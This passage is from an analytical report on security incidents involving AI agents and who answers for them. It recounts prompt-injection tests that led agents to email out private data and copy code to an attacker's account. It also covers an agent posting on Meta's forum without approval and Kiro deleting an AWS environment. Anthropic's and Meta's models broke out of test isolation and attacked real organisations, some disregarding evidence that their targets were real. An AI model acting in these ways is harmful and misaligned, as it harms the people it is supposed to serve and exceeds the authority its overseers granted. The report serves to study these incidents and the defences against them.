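Ordinary software flaws and weaknesses specific to AI can also make each other worse. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) draws on the many tests that the Google-owned security firm ran for clients in 2025. In one, an ordinary fault in access rights let the testers add a lasting instruction to another user's profile. The AI agent then emailed them that person's private data at every login. In another, a customer chatbot handled a hostile message safely at first, but failed to do so when the testers asked it to summarise the application's log, where the message was also stored. This second test supports the worry about Anthropic's incident agent, whose reviewers had treated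 the company's own logs as trusted input.

Companies don't always look for the right problems. Mandiant describes one client whose leaders worried that someone would steal their AI model, although the company was only renting the model. At another client, the developers had left chat histories in users' web browsers, where someone could steal or alter them without breaking into the company's servers.

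A later Mandiant test exposed a gap in a control that several builders recommend, a list of outside addresses that the agent may contact. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an internal assistant that managed a company's code. The testers persuaded it that it was taking part in an authorised security test, and the assistant copied sensitive code to a GitHub account they controlled. The list didn't stop the transfer because the company had approved GitHub. Such a list works much better if it also restricts which accounts the agent can use on each site.

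The wholesaler's tests of the accounts agent should therefore cover the finance system's logins and database access as well as hostile invoices. The developers should also store the agent's instructions where the agent and ordinary users can't edit them, keep earlier versions and set an alert for any change. Wharton recommends similar protections, which cost very little.

### Why these tests can't show how common the weaknesses are

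The published tests show that capable companies can make serious mistakes, but not how many do. IBM's team tests systems regularly and published two examples. Its descriptions of those two would be the same whether it had broken into only two systems out of 50 or all 50. Companies also have little reason to publish a test that found nothing, and companies that never test have no results to publish.

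CodeWall chose its targets in a way that favoured success. Price had asked a model to pick out well-known organisations that published rules for reporting flaws. For CodeWall's *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, he then asked the agent which companies were likely to have the same problems as McKinsey. CodeWall chose the third consultancy, Bain, on the same theory. It broke into all three, but its *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* notes that Bain had properly secured most of the systems CodeWall's agent could see from outside. An attacker needs only one weak system, so a company can secure most of its systems and still be breached.

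Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 16,500 tests by the security company Cobalt over five years. Testers rated 32% of their findings in AI and language model applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. These percentages are shares of findings, so they don't show how many serious faults each application had. An application with three faults, one of them serious, has the same rate as one with 30 faults, ten of them serious.

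The same data suggest that companies are slow to make repairs. They had fixed only 38% of the high-risk findings in AI applications, up from 21% a year earlier, whereas the typical organisation fixes 86% of its high-risk findings overall. In *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, Cobalt's technology chief, Gunter Ollman, attributes the low rate largely to problems inside the models, which customers often can't repair themselves. His explanation fits what the testers found about prompt injection, but not flaws such as a missing login, which companies can fix themselves.

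All of these tests took place at organisations that use Cobalt's service, and the results don't separate internal agents from customer chatbots or bought products. To estimate how common the weaknesses are in internal agents, someone would have to test a random sample of them with the same attacks and publish all the results, including those for agents that resisted the attacks.

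## What reported incidents show about who was responsible

Companies have mostly blamed a person or an outside supplier for incidents involving their own agents. Meta blamed an engineer who followed an agent's advice without checking it, and later the firm that had set up its tests. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. These explanations may be accurate but are incomplete, because the company also decided how much access those people had and whether anyone had to check their work. No company has publicly identified the owner of the agent involved.

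### Advice on Meta's internal forum

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse the question, and the agent posted an answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information broke the story, drawing on internal messages and an incident report.

According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), the agent should have shown its answer only to the engineer. An employee followed its incorrect advice, and Meta staff had unauthorized access to company and user data for almost two hours. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta rated the incident SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale.

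Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". Its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said that a footer marked the answer as automated and that the employee's reply in the thread showed they knew this. In Clayton's view, the agent had only answered a question, and the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks.

This ignores the unapproved post. The engineer who started the agent might have spotted the mistake if they had seen the answer before it was posted, although it isn't clear whether they planned to publish it anyway.

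It also doesn't explain how one employee's action could expose so much data. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent "didn't need privileged access to cause a breach", because it only needed somebody to trust it. So tighter permissions for the agent would not have been enough. Meta could also require a second person to approve any change that opens user data to more staff. This would work equally well against bad advice from a colleague. Meta hasn't said publicly whether it had such a rule.

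### Thirteen hours at Amazon's cloud division

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon sells and its own engineers use. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. GeekWire compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's reply.

Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change an AWS system in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the system for 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

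In its public reply, Amazon acknowledged only a "brief" interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of access rights that a person or program can take on. The role presumably allowed more than it should have. Amazon said no customer had asked about the interruption. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted anything. The deletion claim and the 13-hour figure therefore come only from unnamed sources.

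The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The disagreement was therefore over which part of the company was affected, though someone who read only Amazon's public reply could easily conclude that the event never happened.

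Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. A second engineer can now notice that a role grants too many permissions, or question a decision to delete a working system.

### A wrong answer from an old wiki

Three months later, Amazon's online shop had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times linked the problems to AI, and Amazon published another rebuttal.

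Amazon confirms that one incident involved an AI tool. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes the outage to user error, but adds that its own systems let the error have "broader impact than it should have". It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Amazon doesn't say which incident involved the wiki, so outsiders can't tell whether the bad advice led to the six-hour outage.

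Amazon's internal documents suggest more concern about AI than this. According to Roytburg, a document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the line before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions. In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shop's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI and would introduce "controlled friction" when changing the most critical parts of the shop.

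The deleted line looks bad, though the draft may have been wrong, or whoever removed the line may have had another good reason. Treadwell's note is stronger evidence because he ran the systems involved. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that the meeting was a regular weekly review.

Amazon also denies reports that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. This denial could be consistent with Treadwell's note if the extra friction applies to every important change, with or without AI. The only changes Amazon confirms are fixing the problem and updating its internal guidance.

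As at Meta, the agent only gave advice and a person acted on it. An engineer who had opened the wiki page might have noticed how old it was, but an agent's summary can hide this. A builder can reduce the problem by making the agent show the source and date of its advice, and by assigning someone to keep important pages up to date.

### Who answers for a test environment

In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that the company thought were cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it must break into a fictional target's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access. But the test environment, supplied by an outside firm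 called Irregular, was online because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic.

One model attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in the hour or so before the website hosting it removed it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

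Anthropic acted quickly once it started looking for incidents, but it started only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. It began its review and stopped all its cyber security tests on 23 July, found the three incidents by the next day and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed and which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

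Meta had the same problem with the same partner, Irregular. Willison (2026) quotes a CNN report in which Meta's spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving a model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw at another company. An unnamed source told Mann that the model had also changed that company's internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*).

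Irregular may well have made the mistake, but Meta chose to test its model in Irregular's environment. In an August letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) raised questions about Meta's own containment, its monitoring and how it authorises weaker guardrails during tests. These are reasonable questions for Meta. A company that runs an agent that can break into computers shouldn't rely on a supplier's assurance that the environment is sealed, especially when it could check by trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment.

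Anthropic also named Irregular, but said that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work had missed outside evaluations. It has now asked partners who test unreleased models with reduced safeguards to do the following:

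- Check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent that can't complete a task often looks for another way.
- Tell the model what it may and may not do. Anthropic prefers "You should not access the internet" to "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
- Monitor the run live and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

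In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. When its researchers reran parts of the software package incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

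Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so the misconfiguration and the models' behaviour both contributed. In its first account, published within a week of the discovery, Anthropic had largely excused the models. That is a reason to be cautious about other quick explanations, including Amazon's and Meta's. METR, an independent AI evaluator, has agreed to investigate the four incidents with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff.

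Isolation can also fail when nobody has left a connection open. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

### Cases outside the technology industry

Reports from other industries are less detailed. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a whole finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. According to the summary in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server that held the edited programmes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical failure but said it knew nothing about AI being involved.

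TV4 then investigated and said that human error was to blame and no AI was involved. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so the season can be edited again, but it won't air until 2027. Tom's Hardware reported TV4's denial but kept the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

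TV4 denies that AI was involved at all, which goes further than Amazon's denial. Outsiders can't check either version of events, but on this evidence the case shouldn't count as an agent incident. Either way, a working backup would have saved the season, so whoever was supposed to test the backups shares the responsibility.

In November, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and other American banks had outages. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly applied patches. AI tools had been finding security flaws faster than staff could safely repair them. Bank of America had assigned 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 contractors to the work.

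These outages seem to have come from people applying repairs, not from agents acting alone, but they show how difficult it can be to approve a repair. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. He considers the disruption a necessary phase, like closing a bridge to repair a crack. He may be right, but a bank that asks its engineers to work that fast has accepted that they will make some mistakes.

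### Comparing permissions, review and containment

The table covers the technology companies' cases.

| Case | Whose permissions mattered | Review beforehand | How long it lasted | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's forum | The agent's right to post, and the access of the employee who followed its advice | Nobody approved the post; Meta has not described any review of the employee's change | About two hours | Meta resolved the fault but announced no new rule |
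| Amazon's Kiro | A misconfigured role; Amazon has not said whose | None, according to unnamed sources | 13 hours, according to unnamed sources | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
| Amazon's shop | Probably the engineer's | Not published | Not published | New guidance; Amazon denies new approval rules |
| Anthropic's tests | The models' unintended internet access, and passwords and keys they found | Too little checking of the connection; automated review of some transcripts afterwards | 10 to 34 hours of active work per run; up to seven months before Anthropic noticed | Live monitoring, stronger isolation and rules for partners |
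| Meta's test | The model's unintended internet access | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Meta's two hours and Amazon's 13 hours measure different things. Meta's period ended when staff lost the access they shouldn't have had, while Amazon's would include rebuilding the system. Who was responsible depends heavily on what review the company required, and only Anthropic has described its review requirements in any detail.

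### The dispute over user error

Amazon argues that the same outage could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. There is a lot of truth in this. If a role doesn't allow anyone to delete an environment, neither a tired engineer nor Kiro can delete it. A company that blamed the AI might restrict Kiro and leave the faulty role in place for the next person. Kyler Middleton, a software engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, criticised AWS but made a similar point when she told TechTarget that, "AI or not", there shouldn't be that much access without peer review.

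Amazon controls the roles and the review rules. "User error" could mean a mistake by the engineer who ran Kiro or by a colleague who had set up the role months earlier. Amazon's announced remedy was mandatory peer review, which no individual engineer could have imposed.

Amazon presumably chose peer review because it makes such an outage less likely, which suggests that the lack of it was part of the cause. Amazon could fairly reply that adding a safeguard is not an admission of guilt. It says it looks for lessons in every incident, including ones that customers never notice, and a company that expected each improvement to count against it would make fewer of them.

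The comparison with "any developer tool" has another weakness. With most tools, excessive permissions do nothing until a person gives a destructive command. If the unnamed sources are right, Kiro chose the deletion itself. The risk depends on two things:

chance of an outage = chance that someone or something attempts a destructive action × chance that the permissions allow it

Amazon's argument deals only with permissions, not with how often an engineer or an agent would misuse them. Suppose a faulty role always allows deletion. If an engineer wrongly tries to delete a live system in one task out of 10,000, and an agent does so in one out of 1,000, the role would cause ten times as many outages per task with the agent. These numbers are invented, and an agent might turn out to be more careful than a person. Still, a company can't assume that a role is safe to give to an agent because it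 caused no trouble for years when engineers used it.

Quinn (2026), who advises companies on their AWS bills, makes a harsher objection in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. He thinks Amazon blamed its engineers to protect an AI product it sells, and he can't recall AWS ever demanding a newspaper correction over a routine outage. He also points out that Amazon has laid off thousands of people while pushing the remaining staff to use AI tools, and that mandatory peer review needs people to do it.

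This shows that Amazon had a motive, but it doesn't show that the company's explanation is wrong. Amazon says the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims about the shop, and companies are entitled to object to inaccurate reports. Quinn himself doesn't consider AI coding tools uniquely dangerous or Amazon's outages unusually frequent. But a company with a product to protect should expect people to ask for more evidence, and Amazon could have published a step-by-step account of what Kiro did.

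Clayton, defending Meta, was right that a person could have posted the same bad advice. The Verge replied that a person might have tested it further before sharing it. Neither can prove their case from a single incident.

A more useful question is whether each person had the information, time and authority to prevent the harm. The Meta employee who followed the advice knew that it came from an automated system and could perhaps have checked it, so some of the blame is fair. The engineer who started the agent had no chance to stop the post. Only Meta could have removed the agent's ability to post or required a second approval for changes to data access. The wholesaler's clerk couldn't see the account number, so calling her payment user error would be wrong, even though she pressed the button.

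A company is no less responsible when an engineer is careless. Companies also know roughly how people behave. TechTarget reports that SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, surveyed 1,100 developers. Of those, 96% didn't trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before saving it to the project.

Anthropic's approach to repairs avoids much of the argument over who was responsible, because each party asks what it could have done even if everyone else had failed. The danger is that when a whole company accepts responsibility, no particular person does the necessary work, such as checking the test environment.

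### What the incident collections count

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) gathered 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, a data security company. They used a Claude model to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand. They counted 344 verified cases of agents causing damage relevant to companies, 188 of which involved no attacker.

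They sorted the incidents by effect:

| Effect | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Deleted data, code or cloud systems | 65 |
| Poor access control, or an agent exceeding its rights | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or fake test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Lost or wasted money | 19 |

These add up to 218, not 188. Some incidents may belong in more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference.

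Most of the deletions involved coding agents that were not required to ask first. In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was supposed to be working in a test environment, but it had a problem with its credentials and sent a destructive command to the live system. Recovery took more than two days and relied partly on a three-month-old copy.

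The current version of Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* therefore puts approval for irreversible actions first among its recommended controls, which also include hard limits on spending. This is sensible advice, and PocketOS would also have benefited from a recent backup that the agent couldn't reach. Cyera says these controls would have prevented most of the 344 cases, but that is its own judgement, and it sells such controls.

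The collection is less useful for understanding agents that companies build for themselves. One example is a coding agent that moved money between an individual's cryptocurrency accounts. Another is a Sears customer service system that left records in a publicly accessible database, which could happen without any AI. Three supposedly separate incidents each led to a bill of exactly $47,000, so some may be the same story retold. Halamish and Tokarev also describe the AWS outages as caused by AI tools, without mentioning that Amazon denied this.

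The AI Incident Database's *Meta Internal AI Agent Reportedly Gave Advice That Allegedly Exposed Sensitive Data* describes the forum incident more cautiously, as an allegation. It links to The Verge's article, which credits The Information, so the entry helps readers find the reporting but adds no new evidence. It lists both Meta and the agent as having allegedly developed and deployed the system. This doesn't help much in deciding who was responsible, because an agent can't answer a regulator's questions or compensate anyone.

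*Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), from the OECD's own collection, is an AI-written summary with a notice that it doesn't represent the organisation's official views. Cyera's collection draws on both the AI Incident Database and OECD trackers, so a case that appears in all three doesn't have three independent confirmations.

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents such as Claude Code, which probably explains most of it. Journalists and users may also have started looking for such stories. As with the surveys, the figures don't give a rate per agent.

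### Which incidents become public

Nearly half of the organisations in one Cloud Security Alliance survey reported an agent incident within a year, but only a handful of cases are public in any detail. Most became public by accident. Employees talked to journalists about Amazon, The Information saw Meta's internal messages, and Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Sometimes an outsider publicises a weakness, as CodeWall did with McKinsey's Lilli.

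Journalists prefer famous companies and dramatic failures, so they are more likely to report a deleted database than an agent that has filed invoices under the wrong cost code for months. Halamish and Tokarev think exposed secrets and faulty permissions are especially underreported, because a company can fix them quietly or never notice them.

News reports can also wrongly blame either the agent or a person. Stories about rogue agents attract readers, and the reports about TV4 spread before the broadcaster had finished investigating. Employees who dislike AI tools may also have their own reasons for talking to a reporter. A company that sells those tools, however, has good reason to blame a person.

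When companies disclose incidents voluntarily, the most open one can look the least safe. Anthropic has reported four test incidents and Meta has reported one. But Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts, and Meta hasn't published how widely it searched. Judging safety by the number of disclosures would give companies a reason to search less.

Small companies hardly appear in reported incidents. The wholesaler's bank would probably record its loss as ordinary payment fraud, no journalist would hear about it, and the finance manager would have little reason to tell anyone she isn't legally required to notify.
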